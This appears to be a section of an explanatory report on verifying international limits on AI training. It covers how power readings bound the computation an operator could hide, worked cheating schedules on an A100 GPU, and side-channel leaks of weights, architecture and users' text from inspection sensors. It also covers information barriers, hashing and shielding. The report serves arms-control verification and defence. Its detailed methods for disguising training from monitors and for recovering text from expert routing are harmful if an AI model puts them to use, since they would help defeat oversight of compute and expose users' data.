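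## Can power readings limit how much computation is hidden?

A detector that recognises training shows an inspector what kind of work a chip did. Many AI rules depend instead on the amount of work, measured in operations (individual multiplications and additions). The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week.

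An agreement that limits the number of operations needs some way to check that number. Every operation uses energy, so a power meter is an obvious candidate. A count of operations would not catch every violation, though. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that such totals are too coarse to stop a developer who works in secret.

### When the operator cooperates

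Power gives a good estimate of computation when whoever makes the estimate knows the hardware and the work. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from outside. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers count the cooling units in satellite photographs, calculate how much heat these can remove, and infer how much power the computers use. They then estimate the number of chips:

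chips = power of the computers / (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that support the AI chips. Suppose a site's computers draw 100 MW, each chip draws 1,000 watts and the overhead is 1.74, a factor Epoch AI uses for some servers. The site would have about 57,000 chips. If each can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days.

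That is the most computation the site could do, and the chips may have done far less. The estimate also depends on the type of chip, which Epoch AI often has to infer from data on which companies own which chips.

In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) tested how closely power follows the work a chip does. They ran almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and compared each run's power draw with the share of the chip's top speed that went into the model's own arithmetic. Power rose roughly in a straight line with that share. One line per GPU predicted the power with an error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, close to the variation between repeated runs.

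An inspector would have to estimate operations from power, which magnifies the error. On the A100, each extra percentage point of top speed added only about 4.5 watts, because the chip draws a lot of power even when it does little arithmetic. An 11% error on a reading of 250 watts is about 27 watts, or six percentage points of top speed. Even with large batches, the A100 averaged only 28% of its top speed, so a six-point error is about a fifth of that average.

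Power is an especially poor guide to computation when memory limits the chip's speed. When Enskat and Wiesner raised the batch size on the A100 from 1 to 128, the chip went from 0.4% to 28.1% of its top speed, about 70 times as much, but its power rose only from 189 to 307 watts. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes an earlier study of image classifiers in which operations and energy were closely related among models of the same architecture but hardly related across architectures.

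The operator can tell the inspector the number format, the batch size and the architecture, but a dishonest operator can lie about them or choose them to make the energy readings misleading.

### Why a meter can't count operations

In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues asked how much a power meter reveals when the operator is trying to deceive it. They write the chip's power as:

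P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation costs, and P₀ is the overhead, the power that doesn't go into computation, such as idle draw and cooling. The energy per operation comes from the formula for a chip's power:

r = α × (C / N) × V²

Here α × C is the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations the chip completes in that cycle, and V is the voltage. Clock speed isn't in the formula because, at a given voltage, a chip that runs twice as fast uses twice the power to do twice as many operations per second. It still matters indirectly, because a faster clock needs a higher voltage.

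The meter measures a chip's power draw, but the verifier wants to know how much computation the chip did. Suppose a chip used 1,000 joules on computation. It did 10¹⁵ operations if each took 1 picojoule, or half as many if each took 2 picojoules. Both counts fit the reading equally well, so the verifier can only calculate a range.

The operator controls everything that sets r. Kimpson and colleagues measured the effects of number format, data values and memory use on the A100. The operator can also change the voltage, which they estimate could add a factor of about 1.5. They couldn't measure this because the cluster they used didn't let them set the clock speed.

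If the operator can change r and P₀ freely from moment to moment, faster readings wouldn't help, because a detailed trace reveals no more about the number of operations than the total energy does. Real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily fast, so a verifier who modelled these limits could probably learn more from the trace. Kimpson and colleagues left that for future work.

### The most that could be hidden

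Kimpson and colleagues therefore calculated β, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude. They assumed that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. The formula uses these quantities:

- C_max is the number of operations the chip could do in the period at top speed, in the declared number format.
- h is the declared work as a fraction of C_max.
- r_lo and r_hi are the lowest and highest energy per operation that the declared work could plausibly have.
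- r_cov is the lowest energy per operation of hidden (covert) work.
- ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest plausible overhead energy.
- γ is the top speed in the hidden work's number format divided by the top speed in the declared one.

Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only when the total is too high. An honest operator could use as much as r_hi for each declared operation, plus the highest overhead, and the verifier has to allow for that. A cheating operator runs the declared work at r_lo, keeps the overhead low and spends the difference on hidden work:

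hidden operations ≤ ((r_hi − r_lo) × h × C_max + ΔE₀) / r_cov

Dividing by C_max gives the energy cap:

energy cap = h × (r_hi − r_lo) / r_cov + b, where b = ΔE₀ / (r_cov × C_max)

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, which gives the capacity cap:

capacity cap = γ × (1 − h)

β is the smaller of the two caps.

Suppose that a chip can do 100 operations and the operator declares 50, so h is 0.5. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.5. The overhead is uncertain by 5 units, so b is 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.1. The verifier has to allow 60 units for the declared work, but the operator can do it with 40. That leaves 20 units for hidden work, and the uncertainty in the overhead adds another 5. At 0.5 units each, the operator can run 50 hidden operations, so the energy cap is 0.5. If hidden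 work runs twice as fast as declared work (γ = 2), the free half of the period has room for 100 hidden operations, so the capacity cap is 1.0. β is the smaller cap, 0.5.

The operator also chooses how much work to declare:

| Declared work (h) | Energy cap | Capacity cap | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
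| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Declaring more work gives the operator more cover for hidden work but leaves less time to run it. The operator can hide the most work where these two limits are equal, so the verifier can only guarantee catching hidden work above 0.64.

### What an A100 could hide

To put real numbers into the formula, Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on an A100, with declared work in 16-bit floating point:

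| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Energy per hidden operation, in 8-bit integers | at least 0.51 picojoules |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| Speed of 8-bit relative to 16-bit work (γ) | 2 |

To measure how much energy hidden work uses, the researchers ran a fixed burst of declared work in a ten-second window, added more and more 8-bit multiplications, and recorded how much the energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have attributed to the hidden work some of the idle power that the chip draws anyway. The overhead is uncertain because an idle chip drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. The range also allows 5% for errors in the readings.

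The worst case is β = 1.16, when the operator declares 42% of the chip's capacity. The meter then can't rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the chip could do in the whole period at the declared format's top speed. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit work runs twice as fast as work in the declared format. Without a meter, an operator who declared nothing could reach β = 2.0, so the meter reduces the worst case by less than half.

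The 1.16 is a theoretical limit. It assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead can all draw their minimum power at the same time, which may not be possible on a real chip. It also assumes that both kinds of work run at NVIDIA's published top speeds. At the speeds Kimpson and colleagues reached, β is 0.91.

They therefore also tested an actual cheating schedule. The honest run did a fixed number of declared multiplications on data that made them use a lot of energy, then idled until ten seconds had passed. The cheating run did the same number on data that made them use less energy, and filled the spare time with hidden 8-bit work until its total energy use was about the same. They accepted a cheating run if its energy stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average. The accepted run with the most hidden work used 0.41 of the chip's capacity for that work,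 although its highest-energy repeat passed by less than 1%.

Hiding useful work that takes up 0.41 of the chip's capacity would be much harder. The hidden multiplications use 0.54 picojoules each, about the same as multiplying zeros, which computes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues measured about 2.5 picojoules per multiplication for real language-model work in the same format. At that rate, the same energy would be enough to use only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity.

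The declared work also had to use unusually little energy. In a separate test, processing random numbers meant to resemble a working network's values took nearly as much energy as processing numbers designed to flip every bit. An operator whose declared work is a real chatbot may therefore have little spare energy for hidden computation. Power readings are much less effective against an operator who can invent declared work that suits the deception.

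### What extra information buys

Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how far β falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table includes the knowledge and assumptions from the rows above it.

| What the verifier adds | β | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | Evidence of how the work ran |
| Observes the clock speed and memory use | Not calculated | Fixed clocks, trustworthy chip readings or a new sensor |
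| Re-runs the declared work | 0.34 | The operator's code, model and data |
| Assumes that hidden work costs as much as real language-model work | 0.071 | An assumption about the cheat |
| Rules out the overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 | A chip that is busy throughout |

Even the 1.16 figure depends on the verifier knowing the number format. Otherwise, a declared operation could plausibly use anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, and the energy reading would do little to limit hidden computation.

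The verifier can re-run the declared work on a trusted computer to measure how much energy it should have used. The range between r_lo and r_hi then shrinks to the difference in energy per operation between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%, which supports this assumption for cards of the same model. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as it might be between manufacturers, β would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

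The verifier must also know how fast the operator's chip was running. If the operator may have used a different clock speed, and so a different voltage, the expected energy could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. β would then stay near 1, and re-running the work would barely help the verifier. The operator could let the facility lock its clocks, or chips could sign their own clock readings, but Kimpson and colleagues say that neither method is deployable today. They also suggest reading the clock with an antenna, because a circuit radiates at its switching frequency. The antenna attacks on neural networks tuned to the memory clock, so researchers would still have to show that this works for the processor's clock.

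Re-running the work is a burden on the operator, who has to provide the exact model and inputs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight detailed proposals for agreements and found that only three include re-running. An operator could also hand over inputs other than the ones it used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every cable into and out of a cluster to compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. The verifier could later demand the original data for checks in a secured facility, and the hash would expose a substitution.

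The largest remaining improvement, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as 8-bit work that Kimpson and colleagues measured from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a public language model. This raises the assumed energy of each hidden operation about fivefold. Ignoring multiplications by zero is reasonable, but an operator might find useful work that takes less energy than this one layer, and the verifier has no way to check.

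The verifier might instead assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, because an operator secretly training a large model would probably not use 8-bit integers. This gives 0.66 with only the format check and 0.23 with re-running. But the assumption may already be out of date. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers. Newer chips, unlike the A100, have a fast mode for that format, so hidden training on them could again run twice as fast as declared 16-bit work.

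With every restriction in place, uncertainty about overhead power accounts for about 70% of what remains. A trusted reading of that power would cut β from 0.059 to 0.030.

### From one chip to a treaty limit

A small fraction of a large site's capacity can still be a lot of computation. For example, 10,000 A100s, each able to do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, could do about 2.7 × 10²³ operations a day. If β were 0.66 for every chip, the operator could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ hidden operations in less than six days. If β were 0.059, reaching that limit would take about nine weeks, but the operator would pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² in about 15 hours.

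This calculation only multiplies the result for one chip. Kimpson and colleagues give no formula for a whole site, because an operator could spread the declared work across chips in whichever way hides the most. They measured energy with the A100's own counter. An outside meter would also include cooling and power-supply losses, which would make the overhead more uncertain and β larger.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that developers may need less computation over time to build dangerous systems. If governments lowered their limits in response, cheating would be harder to detect with a power meter, because a cheat would have to hide less computation while β stayed the same.

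### Why training can still be easy to detect

These results are consistent with the high detection rates in the experiments on recognising training. β uses only the total energy, while those detectors use the shape of the signal, such as the dip during an optimizer update or the once-a-second beat at a facility meter.

A site whose power swings between 100 and 70 MW every second can use the same energy in an hour as one that draws a steady 91 MW. A calculation based on energy gives the same result for both, but a detector that looks for regular swings can quickly tell them apart.

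Watching a training run for longer gives a detector more evidence. It also reduces random errors in an energy total, but it doesn't reveal how much energy each operation used. β therefore stays the same fraction of the chip's capacity, and the number of operations the operator could have hidden grows every day.

Which method matters more depends on the agreement. At a site declared for inference only, any large training run is a violation, so the inspector mainly needs to recognise training. If the agreement allows training up to a limit, the inspector also has to know how much computation a run used, which the detectors don't measure.

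Recognising the type of hidden work could help an inspector count it. If the inspector knew the work was training, the formula could use the energy that real training uses instead of the energy used to multiply zeros. Nobody has yet tested the two methods together.

An operator can use a battery to hide the rhythm of the power draw from a facility meter, but the battery can't reduce the energy that the hidden work uses, so the energy limit still applies. Total energy may be the main evidence left to a meter outside the battery, and on the A100 figures, the limit would leave room for a large hidden training run.

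## Would the inspection leak the secrets it should protect?

Honest operators have a good reason to refuse an inspector's sensors, because any signal that shows what kind of work a chip is doing also carries some information about the model or its users. A cheating operator could give the same reason, and the inspector could not easily tell the two apart. An agreement therefore needs sensors that an honest operator can accept.

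Operators have several kinds of secret to protect, and attackers have needed a different signal for each:

| Secret | Signal that exposes it | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Electromagnetic field over the bare chip | 5 to 20 billion |
| Architecture | Radio waves across a room | 8 million, after the receiver removes the carrier wave |
| Architecture | Current in the power cable | 47,000 |
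| Users' text | Traces that a model leaves in shared memory or in a GPU's counters | No physical sensor so far |
| Work schedule | Power draw of the whole building | About 2 |

No sensor design can hide the work schedule from the inspector, so the operator can only limit who sees the sensor's readings. A meter that detects a large training run also shows when the run starts, how long each step takes and when it stops. A competitor could use these facts and the site's power draw to estimate how much computation went into an unreleased model. During inference, the same meter shows how customer demand rises and falls.

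### How slow a sensor has to be

Slower sensors offer the most protection against theft of the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp still labelled about 95% of traces correctly at 38,000 readings a second. Horvath and colleagues extracted weights in *Kraken* with a probe that took 20 billion readings a second, about 500,000 times as many. Their chip ran at 920 MHz, so each reading at the slower rate would cover about 24,000 clock cycles, with many multiplications in each cycle. The effect of a single weight would be lost in the total, which rules out that kind of theft.

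The 95% figure comes from recordings of undisguised workloads. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't report how well a slower sensor detects disguised training, so using one to protect the weights could make cheating easier.

Limiting the number of readings also isn't enough. A chip runs the same layers thousands of times, and a slow sensor reads each repetition at a slightly different point. Someone who puts those readings in the right order can rebuild a signal that changes much faster than the sensor could follow directly. Some oscilloscopes work this way. To prevent this, the sensor needs a physical filter that removes high frequencies before each reading and that software can't switch off. Kimpson's recording equipment had no such filter.

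An agreement should also fix where the sensor sits and which frequencies it receives, because a tuned radio receiver needs far fewer readings per second. Horvath and colleagues used one to detect the influence of a language model's weights with only 4 million readings per second.

The architecture is much harder to protect. An inspector's sensor taking 38,000 readings a second could follow patterns that repeat up to 19,000 times a second. That is about four-fifths of the range of the $3 sensor that Maia and colleagues used to recover architectures, which reached 23,500. Kimpson's probe, at 200,000 readings a second, covers the whole range.

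The slower sensor would miss more of the shortest operations but still record the longer ones. A layer that runs for 2 milliseconds produces 94 readings at the $3 sensor's rate and 76 at 38,000 readings per second. An inspector could therefore probably recover much of a small network's design, although nobody has tried this at the slower rate or on a data-centre GPU.

Inspectors might have an advantage over thieves, who struggle to get labelled recordings from companies that write their own GPU software. In a signature check, the inspector gets a labelled recording by reading the operator's code while recording the signal. The inspector already knows that model's architecture, but the recording could help recover the next model, which would probably run on the same chips and software.

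A much slower sensor might protect the architecture too. The phases of training differ most below 200 cycles a second, which a sensor could capture with a little over 400 readings a second. Each reading would cover about 2.5 milliseconds, longer than the whole layer in the example above. Gargiulo and Kulp tested nothing slower than 38,000 readings a second, so it is unclear how much detection would suffer.

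### Reading users' text from a model's choice of experts

A leak could also expose the operator's customers. Many recent language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model, has 64 experts in each of these layers and uses six per token, which saves most of the computation.

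The router's choice depends on the token and the text before it, so a list of the chosen experts reveals something about the text. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in an open model called OLMoE, including one that responds to legal citations and another that responds to biological and medical terms.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can learn which experts a model uses without seeing its inputs or outputs. The attacker needs a program on the same machine as the model and a shared copy of the software that runs the model. On a CPU, the program observes the shared cache and memory. On a GPU, it either reads the performance counters or times lookups in the small table where the chip keeps recently used memory addresses.

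While the model reads a prompt, the chip groups the tokens by expert, so the attacker learns only how many tokens each expert handled. When the prompts were medical records that followed a fixed template, these counts were enough to identify a patient's illness, out of 116 possibilities, 99.8% of the time. Free-form prompts were harder, and even with exact counts, Ding and colleagues identified the illness in only 56.5% of short ones.

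The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the attacker can see which experts it uses for each token. Ding and colleagues used this to recover 92.8% of the answer's tokens on an ordinary processor and 82.5% on a GPU. They first had to run the same model on known text to learn which experts go with which tokens. When that text came from a different subject area, such as finance instead of medicine, accuracy fell to between 68% and 86%, even with a perfect record of which experts the model used.

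Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, skipped the eavesdropping and assumed that the attacker already had a complete record of the experts. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that picks 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so the choice in one layer can carry up to this much information:

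log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15 bits

For 24 layers, the maximum is about 363 bits. The true figure is much lower because the choices in different layers are related, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimate it is at most 206 bits. But picking out one token from the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so the record could still hold more than enough information to identify each token.

Nuriyev and Kulp trained two decoders to turn the record back into text. One decoded each token separately and recovered 63.1% of them. The other decoded 32 tokens at once, so it could use the surrounding words as clues, and recovered 91.2%. Random errors in the record made the decoder less accurate, but it still worked. The tests covered only short passages from one model, and they didn't check whether a decoder trained on one model works on another.

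Neither study used a physical sensor, so it is not known whether an inspector's probe would reveal the choice of experts. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded current for both DeepSeek-V2 Lite and gpt-oss-20b but examined only the type of work. On a single GPU, experts in the same layer do the same kind of arithmetic with different weights, so they would probably be hard to tell apart with a sensor on the cable.

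The risk is greater if the operator puts the experts on different GPUs. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that the attacker might then only need to see which GPU is active. An inspector with a sensor on every GPU would see that, and 38,000 readings a second could be fast enough. If a model with 24 layers takes 20 milliseconds to produce a token, a sensor at that rate takes about 32 readings per layer. At 400 readings a second, each reading would cover three layers.

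A busy service gives its users some protection because it processes many people's tokens at once, and a sensor would pick up only their combined effect. This signal resembles the counts that Ding and colleagues used to identify illnesses, but it would come from many unrelated conversations.

### Releasing a verdict instead of a recording

The operator can also limit what leaves the site. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because a warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. They have proposed using an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the radiation, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only whether the object passes. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such instruments between 1996 and 2002 but never put them into regular use.

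An information barrier for AI chips would keep each trace in a sealed box at the data centre, run the detector there and release only its verdict. At two bytes per reading, a sensor taking 38,000 readings a second collects about 6.6 gigabytes a day. A daily yes-or-no verdict would release a single bit, far too little to reconstruct an architecture or a conversation.

But a sealed box would make it harder for inspectors to notice a faulty detector. In Kimpson's experiment, a badly chosen threshold made the monitor miss all the hidden training without raising any false alarms. A sealed box with the same fault would report every day that the operator was following the rules. Inspectors could test the box by running known training on the GPU, but they would still struggle to investigate a false alarm without seeing the trace behind it.

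*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) shows how hashing can preserve evidence without handing it over. Devices on a cluster's cables send the verifier only hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

The operator can watch everything the verifier receives. A passive splitter, an optical part with no processor in it, sends the operator a copy of the light that carries the hashes. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own data and confirms that the message contained nothing else. Another device changes the timing of the messages so that the verifier's equipment can't hide information in the gaps between them. Neither side therefore has to trust a processor that the other side controls.

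The same scheme could probably work for sensor traces. The sensor would send the verifier a hash of each trace, and the two sides would open the trace together only after an alarm. But the operator would need its own copy of the readings to check the hashes. It would then know exactly what the sensor detects, which would help a cheating operator disguise its workloads.

### Sensors built for espionage

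All of these safeguards depend on the sensor doing only what its designers say it does, but a rival government could build in hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. A current probe would be a good place for such a function, because it sits inside the server, next to the GPU, for months. Someone could hide a much faster recorder in the same casing.

Baker and colleagues suggest a simple, offline design that both sides examine. They also suggest that all parties use the same sensor, make its design public and perhaps develop it jointly. The operator would watch the sensors being made, scan them, and take apart a random sample. It would limit how much data the sensors can send and check what the data contains. Keeping the sensors offline would also make it harder for the verifier to sabotage many machines with a single command. The operator's staff would accompany visiting inspectors everywhere,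 as in nuclear arms control.

How well the random sample works depends on how many sensors the verifier has tampered with. If a fraction p of the sensors has a hidden function, and the operator takes n of them apart and never overlooks one, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an inspector installs 10,000 sensors and the operator takes apart 300 of them at random. If 100 sensors have a hidden function, the operator has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 do, the chance is 26%. An inspector can miss a few GPUs and still detect a large training run, because such a run needs thousands. But one tampered sensor in the right server might be enough to steal something valuable, so the operator would also need other protection, such as blocking the ways a hidden recorder could send its data out.

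The computers that analyse the readings are harder to inspect than the sensors because their chips are far more complicated. Baker and colleagues suggest putting these computers in a separate building that both sides protect. The verifier would supply and run the machines. The operator would control the building's outer room, limit how much data leaves, and check people for storage devices on their way out. The operator might also have to enclose the room in metal to block radio signals. Someone could still bribe a guard, but operators already accept that risk in their own data centres.

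### Shielding the building

Shielding a data centre would protect it from the antenna attacks that recover neural network architectures from across a room, but it would also block the signals to any antenna an inspector placed outside. Inspectors would therefore have to put their sensors inside the building.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) explains how shielding could also help the inspector. In its scenario, the inspector has put network taps on a cluster's cables, and the operator tries to get the results of hidden work out another way, such as by radio, sound or power lines. MIRI would accept a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, an operator would need more than three years to send out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights.

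The calculation behind the defences uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

The maximum rate at which a signal can carry information is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. To limit a 1 GHz range to 1,000 bits per second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. A steel enclosure around a group of racks would weaken the signal, and a jammer inside would add noise.

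The verifier would also use an antenna inside the enclosure to detect hidden transmitters. The jammer need not mask their signals, because the verifier knows what noise the jammer produces and can subtract it from the recording. The verifier could also switch the jammer off for brief moments that the operator can't predict.

The same enclosure would protect the operator from thieves. According to MIRI, some existing shielded enclosures reduce the power of radio waves between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by a factor of 10 billion. This range includes the signal that Xiao and colleagues used to recover architectures from 6 metres away. An enclosure around AI racks would be harder to seal, because air, water, electricity and data have to pass through it.

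Putting the agreed sensors inside the shield could serve both sides. A current probe on the GPU's power cable doesn't rely on radio waves, so metal walls wouldn't affect it. The sensors' verdicts could leave over a single cable that both sides monitor, as in the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed. The shield would then protect against thieves, block a hidden transmitter in one of the inspector's own sensors, and make it harder for the operator to smuggle out the results of secret work.

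Nobody appears to have built this combination. MIRI based its design on three weeks of research, without a prototype, and recommends that governments build one and try to break it. It estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per eight racks, less than 0.5% of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the site and don't try to work out how.

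Power lines are a weak point. MIRI found that even filters sold for high-security sites usually let through signals of several kilohertz, and most of the signal from AI work lies below 20 kHz. It is not known whether enough of this signal gets past the servers' power supplies for a thief to recover a model's architecture from the line. MIRI suggests adding noise to each power cable in a way that lets only the verifier subtract it.

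Jammers could also give the verifier a way to steal the operator's data. The verifier has to control the noise and keep it unpredictable, so it could hide stolen data there. Cankaya and colleagues avoid a similar problem in network traffic by having both sides contribute to each random number, so that neither controls the result. This wouldn't suit a jammer, because an operator who knew the noise could subtract it and recover a hidden transmission. The operator would have to rely on the shield to contain the jammer's signal.

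### How defences against theft affect the inspector

Operators can also protect themselves by changing how they run a model. The effect on an inspector depends mainly on whether the change happens faster or slower than the patterns the inspector is looking for.

Masking obscures fast signals by mixing random numbers into each calculation, but a training step would keep its three phases, so a slow sensor should still detect the dip in power during the update. The extra calculations would take time and energy, so inspectors would need new reference recordings. Masking could also help an inspector who estimates hidden work from energy use, because a cheating operator would be much less able to save energy by choosing data that flips few bits. The inspector would need proof that the masking was running.

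Shuffling should also leave the inspector's signal mostly intact. A chip can change the order of the multiplications within a layer, but it can't run a layer before the one that supplies its input, so the overall rhythm of the work stays the same.

Some defences against the leak of users' text work at a similar speed. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest spreading work evenly across the experts, adding useless calculations, making the routing slightly random and periodically renumbering the experts. They didn't measure how much these changes would slow the model or reduce its quality.

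The slower defences would also hide the operator's work from the inspector. Running a busy second program largely hid networks from the cable sensor that Maia and colleagues used, and it could also hide training from an inspector's sensor on the same cable. This defence closely resembles Kimpson's co-located training, so a signature check that flagged hidden training would probably flag an honest operator's noise program too.

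The inspector could include the noise program in the reference recording, but the check would then accept a wider range of signals. The inspector would also have to confirm that the program's calculations were useless, for example by reading its code, because a cheating operator could label a training run as noise. Filling the gaps between steps causes the same problem, because an operator can use it to hide an optimizer update as well as an architecture.

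An agreement could allow masking and shuffling within layers but require operators to declare anything that fills gaps or runs in the background. A site declared for inference only has no optimizer updates to hide, so the inspector could reasonably ask the operator to use shielding instead, which blocks a thief's antenna without changing the current in the power cable.
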